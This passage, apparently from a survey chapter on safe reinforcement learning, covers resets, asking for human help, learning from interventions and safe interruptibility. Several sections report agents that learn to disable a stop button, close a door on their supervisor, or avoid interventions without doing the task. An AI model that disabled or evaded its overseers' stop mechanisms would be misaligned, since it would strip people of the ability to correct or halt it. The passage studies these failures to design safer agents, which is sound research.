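The cheetah probably earned more because the aborts kept it from wasting training time at the bottom of the cliff. Allowing more reset attempts wastes training time when a robot really is stuck, since it learns nothing while it keeps trying. Eysenbach and colleagues ran each experiment five times. Their figures show the median of only the runs that solved the task, which they say was all five in most experiments.

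The reset policy also helped where there was no danger. An agent with only a forward policy could catch the ball once and then collect the maximum reward by holding it in the cup, so it never practised catching from below. For the peg, Eysenbach and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the forward policy pulled the peg out and the reset policy put it back. The robot aborted trials when the peg was about as far from the hole as the reset policy could handle. Insertion therefore became harder as the robot improved, and the robot learned to insert the peg, which an agent practising only insertion never did.

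### Why the stop is least reliable at the start

A reset critic learns that a state is irreversible when the reset policy tries to return from it and fails. At the start of training, it has no such failures to learn from. If the reset policy has retrieved every puck so far, all five critics in the example might give a push over the edge a value of 0.9, and even the pessimistic rule would allow it. The critics improve as more pucks fall, but by then the forward policy usually makes fewer mistakes too. The stop is therefore least reliable early in training, when mistakes are most common. Lipton and colleagues' fear model has the same weakness.

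Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and gone through a manual reset. They therefore aim to reduce hard resets rather than eliminate them. Using several critics makes the agent somewhat more cautious in unfamiliar states, but only if the critics' estimates differ there.

This is acceptable when a failure means a puck on the floor, but much less so when the robot can injure someone or destroy itself. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They ran all their experiments in simulation, where the program could read the exact state to check whether a reset had worked. A physical robot would have to judge this from its sensors.

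A better algorithm alone cannot solve the problem. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot work out which is which from its experience. It can guarantee a good result only if its mistakes are recoverable or it has prior knowledge or outside help.

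In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) provide prior knowledge by first training a safety policy and its critics in a simulator. A new policy then learns to reach different goals, and the safety policy takes over when the critics estimate that the chance of avoiding a later failure is too low. They tested this on a simulated drone and a cart that has to balance its pole while moving to a target. The method made far fewer mistakes than ordinary training, though the number depended heavily on the pretraining. It assumes that the pole falls the same way everywhere on the track, and the critics would not account for a hazard missing from the simulator, such as a gap in the rails.

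Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor what to do whenever a state is too unlike those it has seen. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that it asks less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states and that the mentor always answers.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe the state, the limit on the total reward lost over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Halving the average loss per step then takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, which is 16 times for n = 1 and about 4 million times for n = 10. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. If every situation is far from its past experience, the agent cannot safely learn when acting would be beneficial.

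### Calling a person only when the robot is stuck

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes PAINT, a system in which the robot decides when to call a person for help. PAINT trains a classifier to estimate whether a state is reversible, meaning that the robot could still get back to the start without help. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot usually takes a few hundred random actions to collect more examples of being stuck, then requests a reset. Random movements are harmless in a simulator but could damage a physical arm jammed against a table.

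When the person resets the robot, they also label the states it has been through since the last reset. Once the robot has entered an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible too, so the person only has to find where the change happened, not label every state. PAINT has them label the middle state of the recording, then the middle state of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A recording of 25,000 steps needs only about 15 labels.

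PAINT also trains the policy to avoid getting stuck. Whenever an action leads to an irreversible state, the critic's target becomes

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest reward in the task and ε is a small extra penalty. This is the value of receiving slightly less than the worst reward forever. In the earlier example, where a reward of −1 per step made dropping the pole attractive, an ε of 0.1 gives a target of −110. That is worse than the −100 for never reaching the mark, so the robot has no reason to get stuck on purpose.

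Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in four simulated tasks. In the maze task, the agent could fall into a trench, and the environment reset every 500 steps whether or not the agent requested a reset.

| Task | How the robot gets stuck | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Enters a trench | 3,260 | Fixed schedule |
| Moving a mug | Drops the mug out of reach | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Drops the peg off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
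| Running at a set speed | Flips onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Labelling every state would have taken 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million in the running task. In the last three tasks, the person answered an average of about 12 to 17 questions per reset. In the maze, asking only when the classifier was unsure reduced the total to fewer than 100 labels, with a similar success rate.

In the mug and peg tasks, Xie and colleagues report that PAINT needed far fewer resets than *Leave No Trace*, and up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. *Leave No Trace* requests a reset whenever its reset policy fails to get back, even if the policy merely lacks skill, while PAINT requests one only if it classifies the state as irreversible. But the comparison was somewhat unfavourable to *Leave No Trace*, which had no labels to learn from and could request a reset after one failed return, although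 its own experiments showed that more attempts can avoid many hard resets.

Like other learned stops, PAINT's is weak early in training. For the mug task, Xie and colleagues gave the classifier 1,000 examples of irreversible states before training began. They also warn that if a robot first gets stuck late in training, the classifier may misclassify the new state as reversible and delay the call for help for a long time. Scheduled resets, every 200,000 steps in the mug task and every 100,000 in the peg task, limit the delay. A physical robot training unattended would need a similar backup.

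Mistakes by the person also matter. In one maze experiment, a fifth of the labelled states inside the trenches were wrongly labelled reversible. The agent succeeded 60% of the time when PAINT requested labels for a window of ten neighbouring states and used the majority label, and less often with smaller windows.

### Learned calls in newer experiments

Calls from a robot can help people who have other work to do. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors. They also had to check the labels on objects the robot had detected. If the robot got stuck, they could mark a point on the map for it to walk to.

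Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. One had no alerts, one used a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot barely moved or stopped covering new ground, and one used a policy trained on simulated missions. The learned policy's alerts depended on whether the robot could make progress alone and whether help was likely to be useful.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
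|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

When people had to notice problems themselves, their workload was highest and the robot covered the least ground. Most participants were novices, so the gains may be smaller for experienced operators.

One person can also help several robots. In *ARMADA* (2025), by Yu, Lv and colleagues, a system compares each robot arm's movements with demonstrations and calls an idle operator when the two differ too much. The detector was nearly 95% accurate on four real tasks. After several rounds of training, people intervened less than half as often as with earlier methods that required constant supervision. The arms learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

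A simple hand-written check can do better than a learned reset. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained large pre-trained robot models on simulated pick-and-place tasks, with a scheduled reset only every 32 tasks. Adding a learned reset task based on *Leave No Trace* worked no better than the schedule alone. A script that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of reach raised success from 14% to 64%. It also gave better results for the same number of resets. The learned version had no early aborts, so the comparison did not test the full *Leave No Trace* method. The script also read the objects' positions directly from the simulator.

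A camera can make a similar check on a real table. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, used one with a low-cost arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. Under one rule, the arm called a person only when the camera showed the cube out of reach. Under the other, it also called after two failures in a row, a condition much like the limit on reset attempts in *Leave No Trace*. The extra condition raised the number of interventions per success from 0.14 to 0.29 and saved no robot time.

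Two failures in a row did not reliably indicate that the arm was stuck. After failing to place the cube in the tray, it succeeded on the next try 8 times out of 13, which was about its success rate across all placing attempts. The experiment used only 51 minutes of robot time, and the difference in success rates between the two rules was not statistically significant. The arm's policies did not change during the test, so it doesn't show how well either rule would work while a robot is still learning.

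## What a policy learns from being stopped

The self-driving car earned reward for distance, and the safety driver's interventions only stopped it from earning more. The stop rules built from demonstrations were also designed for tasks that already had a reward. But for many tasks, nobody can write down a reward. For example, a program cannot easily measure how well a robot arm is unfolding a cloth, but a person watching can see when it is going badly. If the person's interventions are the only feedback, the agent has to learn the task from them.

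### A penalty for each intervention

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns interventions into a reward. A step earns −1 if a person intervenes straight after it and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so it learns to make interventions rare. The person may take over for a few steps before handing back control. The algorithm learns from those steps too, but it does not assume that the person acted well.

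Imitation learning assumes that the person who intervenes is good at the task. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while an agent that loses reward for the intervention learns to avoid such situations. The second agent can therefore learn from someone who isn't good at the task, as long as they can recognise when it is going wrong.

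To test this, Luo and colleagues used simulated experts whose skill and judgement they could vary separately. Each expert compared the agent's action with its own, using a separate estimate of how valuable each action was. It intervened about 95% of the time when its own action was clearly better, and about 5% of the time otherwise. The table shows the final scores on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

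| Expert's own score | Poor judgement | Medium judgement | Good judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| About 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

RLIF learned a better policy from an expert that could barely walk but judged well when to intervene than from one that walked well but had poor timing. The policy trained with the weak expert scored 79, although this varied enormously between runs. An imitation method that copied the same expert's takeovers scored between 12 and 20, depending on when the expert intervened. RLIF scored only 19 when this expert intervened at random, so most of the information came from the timing of the interventions.

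Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm, which started with five imperfect demonstrations. After 20 minutes, including resets, it fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95% of trials.

### Why many policies avoid every stop

In RLIF, a policy's total reward can never exceed 0, and every policy that never provokes an intervention scores exactly 0. A policy that does the task well can therefore score no higher than one that merely gives the observer no reason to step in.

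Pronovost and colleagues illustrate the problem using Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. In one experiment, an emergency stop ended the episode if the craft descended too quickly near the ground. The craft could avoid the stop by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. The policy trained with RLIF's reward learned to stay in the air.

Their analysis uses two quantities. The first, φ(s, a), is the probability that the observer stops the agent when it takes action a in state s. The second, d(s, a), is the share of its time that a policy spends taking that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. The average chance of a stop is then

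I(d) = sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

This is zero only if the policy spends no time on actions that could trigger a stop. The formula does not otherwise limit how the policy spends its time.

Pronovost and colleagues describe this geometrically. The achievable values of d form a solid with flat sides, usually in far more than three dimensions. Because I(d) is a weighted sum, its lowest points form a corner, an edge or a whole face of that solid. If the observer stops every action that differs from the best policy's, I(d) is lowest at a single corner, and avoiding stops amounts to solving the task. If the observer stops only one bad action in one state, I(d) is lowest across a large face that contains both good and useless policies.

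They call stops informative if the policies that best avoid them all earn similar task rewards. Suppose landing is worth 100 points and hovering 0. If the observer stops only fast descents, the best and worst of these policies differ by 100 points. If the observer also stops any craft that hovers or climbs, the gap shrinks to the difference between a neat landing and a clumsy one.

Avoiding stops can still require planning. An observer may not object when the craft cuts its engine at high altitude, but the craft may then fall too fast to slow down in time, making a later stop unavoidable. A policy that avoids every stop therefore cannot cut the engine there, even though doing so does not immediately trigger a stop.

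The algorithm behind RLIF adds a bonus for varied actions to encourage exploration. Pronovost and colleagues prove that when this bonus is very small, RLIF in effect chooses the most random behaviour that avoids stops. That would explain why the lander favours open sky, where it can do almost anything without being stopped, while near the ground it has to control its speed.

These results are compatible with the high scores on Walker2d. The simulated expert there could intervene in any state where the agent's action was worse than its own, so a useless policy was unlikely to avoid interventions.

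### Keeping the earlier policy as a guide

Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It starts from a policy π₀ that already has some idea of the task, for instance because it learned to imitate demonstrations. The new policy π maximises

J(π) = average of Σ γᵗ [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω D(s_t)]

where D(s) measures how far π differs from π₀ in state s, and ω sets how much that difference matters. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

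D(s) = sum over all actions a of π(a|s) × ln(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s))

It is zero when both policies choose each action with the same probability, and it grows as their choices diverge.

Suppose π₀ descends with probability 0.8 and hovers with probability 0.2 on every step. A policy that always descends has a divergence of −ln 0.8, or 0.22 per step, while one that always hovers has −ln 0.2, or 1.61. With ω = 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty over an endless episode is 0.022 for descending and 0.16 for hovering. If neither policy triggers a stop, both get the same reward under RLIF, but descending gets a higher reward under RIFT. An immediate stop carries a penalty of 1, so the agent still has a strong incentive to give up any part of its earlier behaviour that triggers one.

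The best policy under this objective has an average chance of a stop no higher than π₀'s. Because π₀ has zero divergence, the lowest possible, any policy that differs from it is penalized. To score at least as well as π₀ overall, that policy must offset the penalty by triggering fewer stops.

This guarantee covers stops, not task success. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that when several kinds of behaviour avoid stops equally well, no fixed way of choosing between them is best for every task reward. RIFT therefore works only if π₀ contains useful information that the stops do not. They tested this by giving RIFT a π₀ that had learned only to avoid stops. That policy solved the task nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate.

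RIFT uses residual Q-learning. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that this method adapts an existing policy to an additional reward without requiring the original one. In RIFT, the existing policy is π₀, the additional reward is the −1 for a stop, and π₀'s action preferences take the place of the missing task reward.

The experts in these experiments were all simulated. In the main tests, the expert was a policy trained on the true task reward, and it stopped the agent whenever the agent's action was worse than its own by more than a set margin. RIFT did better than RLIF in Lunar Lander and in two simulated running and walking tasks, with the largest advantage when stops were uninformative and π₀ was good. The version of RLIF in this comparison was RIFT with ω set to zero. It learned from emergency stops alone, without the takeovers that Luo and colleagues' agents had.

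Some of the lander tests used hand-written stop rules instead. When the rule covered only horizontal measurements, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which the rule did nothing to prevent. In another test, the limit on descent speed was so strict that it would have stopped the expert too. Under that limit, RIFT's policies approached the ground more slowly than the expert or π₀, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

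Each run lasted 2.5 million steps. At 10 steps per second, the rate of Luo and colleagues' robot arm, a person would have to watch each run for about 69 hours, not counting resets. RIFT can reuse old data, which should help, but these experiments do not show how well it would work with as much supervision as a person could realistically provide.

### Late stops

A late stop puts the penalty on the wrong action. Pronovost and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander by delaying every stop by a fixed number of steps. If the episode ended before the delay was over, the stop came on the episode's last step. The table shows the share of successful landings after training.

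| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Lunar Lander simulates 50 steps per second, so a delay of 32 steps lasts 0.64 seconds, less than the 0.83 seconds that Californian test drivers took to respond to an alert. RLIF's results varied too much between runs to show a steady trend for delays shorter than 32 steps, but RLIF clearly failed at 32.

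With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 32 steps late can still reach the original mistake at about 72% of its strength. But it also penalizes everything the agent did in between, including sensible attempts to recover. RLIF has no other information to distinguish the mistake from those attempts. RIFT can fall back on π₀, which is probably why the delay affected it so little. The test did not include the variation in people's delays from one stop to the next.

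Late takeovers cause a related problem in imitation learning. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid the tree but may not learn to stay on the path. Zhu, Meger and Dudek trained a simulated humanoid on equally large sets of takeovers from a simulated expert. Its average reward was 4,165 when the delays were short, 3,714 when moderate and 3,343 when long.

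Labelling a longer stretch of behaviour as bad does not solve the problem. When Zhu and colleagues did this for all 30 steps before each takeover, the policy performed poorly, probably because many of those steps were fine. In their own method, the person rates how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash. The method then compares stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that did not, and learns a penalty for each action that would explain the difference.

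In a test with human supervisors on a simulated highway, the policy trained this way crashed or left the road in 50% of episodes, compared with 85% for a policy that only imitated the takeovers. Adding recordings of unsupervised driving reduced the figure to 34%.

*Res-HIL* (2026) uses a simpler compromise for robot hands that also learn from a task reward. It spreads a penalty over the last few steps before a takeover, with the largest share on the final step. It penalizes only the first few takeovers in each episode, so that the penalties do not outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

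### False stops and missed stops

Pronovost and colleagues also added random errors to the simulated observer's decisions. The table again shows the share of successful landings after training.

| Error probability | False stops: RLIF | False stops: RIFT | Missed stops: RLIF | Missed stops: RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
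| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

A false-stop probability of 0.9 means a 90% chance of at least one false stop during a flight of typical length, whereas a missed-stop probability of 0.9 means a 90% chance of missing the danger on each step when a stop is due. If a flight lasts 200 steps, a 90% chance of a false stop corresponds to about 1.1% per step. RIFT therefore did slightly worse with an observer who made a false stop on about one step in a hundred than with one who missed 99% of the stops that were due.

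Missed stops reduce the average penalty for a dangerous action but change nothing else. If the observer misses 90% of due stops, that penalty falls from 1 to 0.1, which is still more than the penalty for a safe action. The observer also gets another chance on the next step, so if the craft keeps falling too fast for 20 steps, the probability that the observer misses it every time is about 12%.

A false stop also takes away the experience that would have followed. Landing comes last, so the agent loses the part of the flight it most needs to practise. At an error probability of 0.9, only one good flight in ten continues to the ground. At 0.99, only one in a hundred does, and RIFT's advantage over RLIF disappears.

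As with the stop rules built from demonstrations, this ranking compares how the two errors affect learning, not how much physical harm they cause. The table gives success rates after training, with the observer switched off, and does not count crashes during training.

### When people decide to step in

Most of these simulated experts react to a single bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do the same. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 steps of data. The study then used a separately trained value function to evaluate the arm's actions.

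The arm's actions were about equally good whether or not the person intervened. The clearer difference was in the estimated value, which had stopped rising or begun to fall in the steps before a takeover. People seemed to step in because the arm wasn't making progress.

A model based on recent progress predicted 61% of the takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. But only 18% of the takeovers predicted by the first model and 11% of those predicted by the second actually happened, so much of people's timing remains unexplained. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) likewise found that several features of a robot's motion, such as alignment and efficiency, predict human corrections better than a single measure of how good the robot's behaviour is.

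If people watching the lunar lander behaved the same way, they would also stop a craft that hovered for too long. Their stops would be more informative than those triggered by a rule about descent speed, but would depend on what happened over many steps. Someone whose only job is to prevent accidents might let the craft hover. The participants in the robot study could not cause damage and were expected to intervene when progress was poor as well as when the arm was failing, so their behaviour may not carry over to dangerous machines.

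In a second experiment, four people supervised several learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF learned neither task within the limits, which were 8,000 steps for one and 12,000 for the other. Luo and colleagues' robot needed at most 12,000 steps to learn peg insertion from a person's interventions, so RLIF can work with that little training. But the tasks and starting data were different, and it isn't clear from either study which difference mattered.

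Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, rewards the person's corrective actions instead of penalising what came before. A simple bonus would be risky because it would also raise the value of the states leading up to a takeover, and the agent could learn to get stuck. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other leaves it out and estimates future value, so the bonus does not spread to earlier steps. The method only works if the person takes over, because an emergency stop provides no corrective action to reward.

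### How to record a human stop

A stop for a dangerous descent looks like a termination as Towers and colleagues define it, because it depends on the state the craft has reached. RIFT nevertheless records it as a truncation. If e is 1 when the observer stops the agent and 0 otherwise, the two possible learning targets for a stopped step are:

- as a termination, y = −e
- as a truncation, y = −e + γV(s′)

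Pronovost and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to count a stop as a termination. Residual Q-learning assumes that actions have the same consequences as they did for the policy π₀. Counting a stop as a termination breaks this assumption, because an action that used to lead to another state now ends the task.

They also tested this in practice in Lunar Lander, recording stops as terminations but removing the penalty, so that every reward from the observer was zero. The policy should have stayed close to π₀, but it learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed.

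The proposed explanation is that when an episode ends, an agent loses everything it could have gained later, and this loss outweighs the pull toward the earlier policy, π₀. The objective J(π) alone does not predict this, because without stop penalties a policy identical to π₀ scores zero whether or not the episode ends early. But the practical algorithm approximates π₀ and adds a separate bonus for varied actions. These can give later steps a positive estimated value, which makes termination an unintended penalty.

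Ainsworth and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately end the episode with no further reward. This works because their agent also receives a task reward that is never negative, which gives it an incentive both to avoid stops and to do the task. In RIFT's setting the task reward is unknown, so hovering forever appears to carry almost no penalty. The only incentive to land comes from π₀, and a large hidden penalty for stops can easily outweigh it.

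The agent would learn nothing from a stop treated only as a truncation, so RIFT adds a separate penalty of −1, which lets the designer control how much a stop matters. The value estimate V(s′) may still be poor, as with any human stop treated as a truncation.

When the task reward is known, a designer can also keep the observer's decisions out of the value estimates. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* penalises a robot hand's policy for predicted takeovers but leaves those predictions out of the critic's estimates of future reward. It does so because the predictions reflect the operator's habits, and a cautious operator may step in when the task is going well. If the critic included them, the operator's caution would lower the estimated value of every state that led to a predicted takeover.

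## Whether agents learn to avoid or disable the stop

RLIF and RIFT train an agent to make interventions rare. The agent can do this by behaving well or by making the stop harder to use. Suppose a robot happens to close a door between itself and its supervisor. The supervisor can't reach the button, the episode runs longer and the robot collects more reward, so the learning algorithm reinforces closing the door. This can happen even if the robot has no information about the button. If the robot loses reward at every step, the incentive reverses and it may learn to get itself stopped.

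Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give an example in which the robot has no button to disable. A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The robot learns to stay indoors and sort, although its owners care more about the boxes outside. They stop it to keep it dry, but it learns from the lost reward as if the interruption were part of the task.

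### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. Their description has three parts:

- I(s), the trigger, is the probability that state s calls for an interruption.
- π_INT, the interruption policy, is what the agent does when interrupted, such as standing still or stepping back from an edge.
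- θ is the probability that the agent obeys once the trigger has fired.

In state s, the agent therefore follows π_INT with probability θ × I(s) and its own policy π the rest of the time.

An agent is safely interruptible if its policy π still approaches the best policy for the task without interruptions. The warehouse robot would keep going out for boxes, even though people would keep carrying it in when it rained.

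This definition assumes that the designer has chosen the right reward. Interruptions then add no information about the task, so they should not change what the agent learns to do. The agent may earn less reward this way, since a robot that took being stopped in the rain into account would earn more by sorting.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. They differ only in the learning target:

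- Q-learning: y = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- Sarsa: y = r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including any interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in an environment with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a earns 1 and keeps the agent there, while action b earns 0 and returns it to state 1. A supervisor interrupts only in state 2, by forcing the agent to take action b.

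Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and always choosing b in state 1 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The table shows what each algorithm eventually learns about state 1 if the supervisor interrupts on half the steps in state 2.

| Algorithm | Value of a | Value of b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 | a |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 1.27 = 1.63 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.8 | b |

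Q-learning's target always uses the best action in state 2, even when the supervisor is about to force the other one. From a forced step, the agent learns only that b earns 0 there. Sarsa's target includes the forced actions, which lower the value of state 2 to 1.27, so the Sarsa agent stays in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. In this example, Sarsa's choice changes when the supervisor interrupts more than about 22% of the steps in state 2.

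Sarsa's choice earns more while the interruptions last, since always choosing action a would then be worth only 1.6. But it isn't the best policy for the original task. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe Sarsa, a variant that draws the a′ in the target from the agent's own policy, even when the supervisor has forced a different action.

These results depend on the episode continuing after an interruption. DDPG, the algorithm that trained the self-driving Twizy, also computes its target from the policy's own next action. But Kendall and colleagues recorded each intervention as the end of the episode, so their agent learned to avoid interventions, as they intended.

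### Exploration and ignored stops

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. It also assumes bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, while the share of its own choices that are random falls towards zero.

An interruption that always succeeds can make this exploration impossible. If the supervisor forces b on every step in state 2, the agent never finds out what a earns there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some stops and make this rarer over time, so that θ rises towards 1. One schedule that works is

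θ = 1 − c/√n

where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores one stop in ten on its 100th visit and one in a hundred on its 10,000th. A smaller constant means fewer ignored stops, but the agent then takes longer to learn about the actions that the stops prevent.

This is acceptable for a robot in the rain but not for one at the edge of a cliff, which would have to ignore some stops and go over the edge. If the robot couldn't climb back, the assumption that every state is reachable from every other would also be false. The guarantee describes only what happens in the limit of unlimited training, so it doesn't limit how much the interruptions distort behaviour during training.

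Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present it as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it expects shutdown to reduce its reward.

### Grid worlds with a stop button

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two neural-network agents in a small warehouse. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, and each step cost 1. On the way, the agent had to cross a square where, half the time, an interruption held it in place until the episode ended at 100 steps. It could first detour to a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm, ignored the button, but only after Leike and colleagues changed the program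 to record the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed.

Riedl and Harrison (2017) used another grid in *Enter the Matrix*. The agent earned 10 points for each step on a blue square and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a stop button, which moved the agent away from the blue square in a random direction. The agent could disable the button by going to it and taking a "disable" action. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

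| Condition | Reward per trial | Agent disables the button |
|---|---|---|
| No presses | 9,967 | No |
| Presses only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Presses during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Presses during training, with simulated continuation | 9,967 | No |
| Simulated continuation without the gradual return | 9,758 | No |

When the button presses began only after training, the agent lost 43% of its reward, but it had never learned that disabling the button could help. An agent that experienced presses during training learned to disable the button first and then go to the blue square. It lost only 22 points by taking this detour, the equivalent of two steps away from the square.

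This agent used Q-learning, which according to Orseau and Armstrong should ignore interruptions. It disabled the button anyway, probably because the algorithm did not record the forced movements as the agent's own actions. From its data, the agent could learn only that standing on the blue square sometimes led to a sudden move elsewhere, and that this stopped once it had disabled the button.

### Continuing the task in a simulation

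Riedl and Harrison removed the incentive by letting the agent keep earning reward after a stop:

1. When the person presses the button, the system halts the robot and allows the person to steer it. It also connects the agent's inputs and commands to a simulation of the same task, where the agent continues to work and learn.
2. When the person releases the button, a copy of the agent that cannot learn guides the robot back to its task. The original agent stays in the simulation.
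3. Once the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received, the system deletes the copy and reconnects the original.

With this method, the agent received the same reward as if nobody had pressed the button, so disabling it would only have wasted steps. The score of 9,967 includes simulated rewards. The robot itself spent 263 of the 1,000 steps under the person's control or on its way back.

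The gradual return in steps 2 and 3 was necessary. Without it, the agent lost some reward each time it had to walk back to the blue square. It still did not learn to disable the button in the original grid, but it learned to do so every time after Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one square and removed the penalty for being elsewhere. With the gradual return, the agent left the button alone in that grid too.

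Riedl and Harrison tested the method only in grids, where the simulation can match the "real" world exactly, and they do not prove that it always works. A simulation of a physical robot would need realistic images and physics, because the agent could learn to avoid or seek the button if the simulated task were noticeably harder or easier than the real one. An accurate simulation might also continue into the accident that the person had just prevented. The agent would then lose reward after the press, though it might learn to avoid the accident.

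### Agents that ignore stops can also ignore damage

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt study situations where the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose, such as when a supervisor overrides the agent or a motor is damaged. They compare Q-learning, Safe Sarsa, standard Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of a policy and keeps the changes that increase total reward.

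One test used Leike and colleagues' warehouse with the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lay between the agent and its goal. Drinking it earned a small reward but made many of the agent's later actions random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Standard Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

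None of the algorithms did the right thing in both tests. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa learn as though the agent will always carry out its chosen actions, so they ignore both the supervisor and the effects of the whisky. Standard Sarsa and the evolution strategy take both into account. Safe Sarsa is on-policy, so being off-policy is not what makes an algorithm ignore interruptions.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by recording the two kinds of change differently. After a supervisor's override, the algorithm should learn from the action carried out. After a drunken stumble, it should learn from the action the agent chose, so that the stumble counts as a consequence of that choice. But the designer has to know which changes the agent should ignore.

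An agent that ignores interruptions can also have trouble when it regains control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone whose policy used a memory of earlier observations to avoid other aircraft. The memory kept updating while another controller temporarily chose the manoeuvres, and this made collisions more likely after the policy regained control. Three designs gave the policy information about the interruption, and the best one reduced these collisions by 74% without worsening the policy's performance on uninterrupted flights.

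### Several agents that learn together

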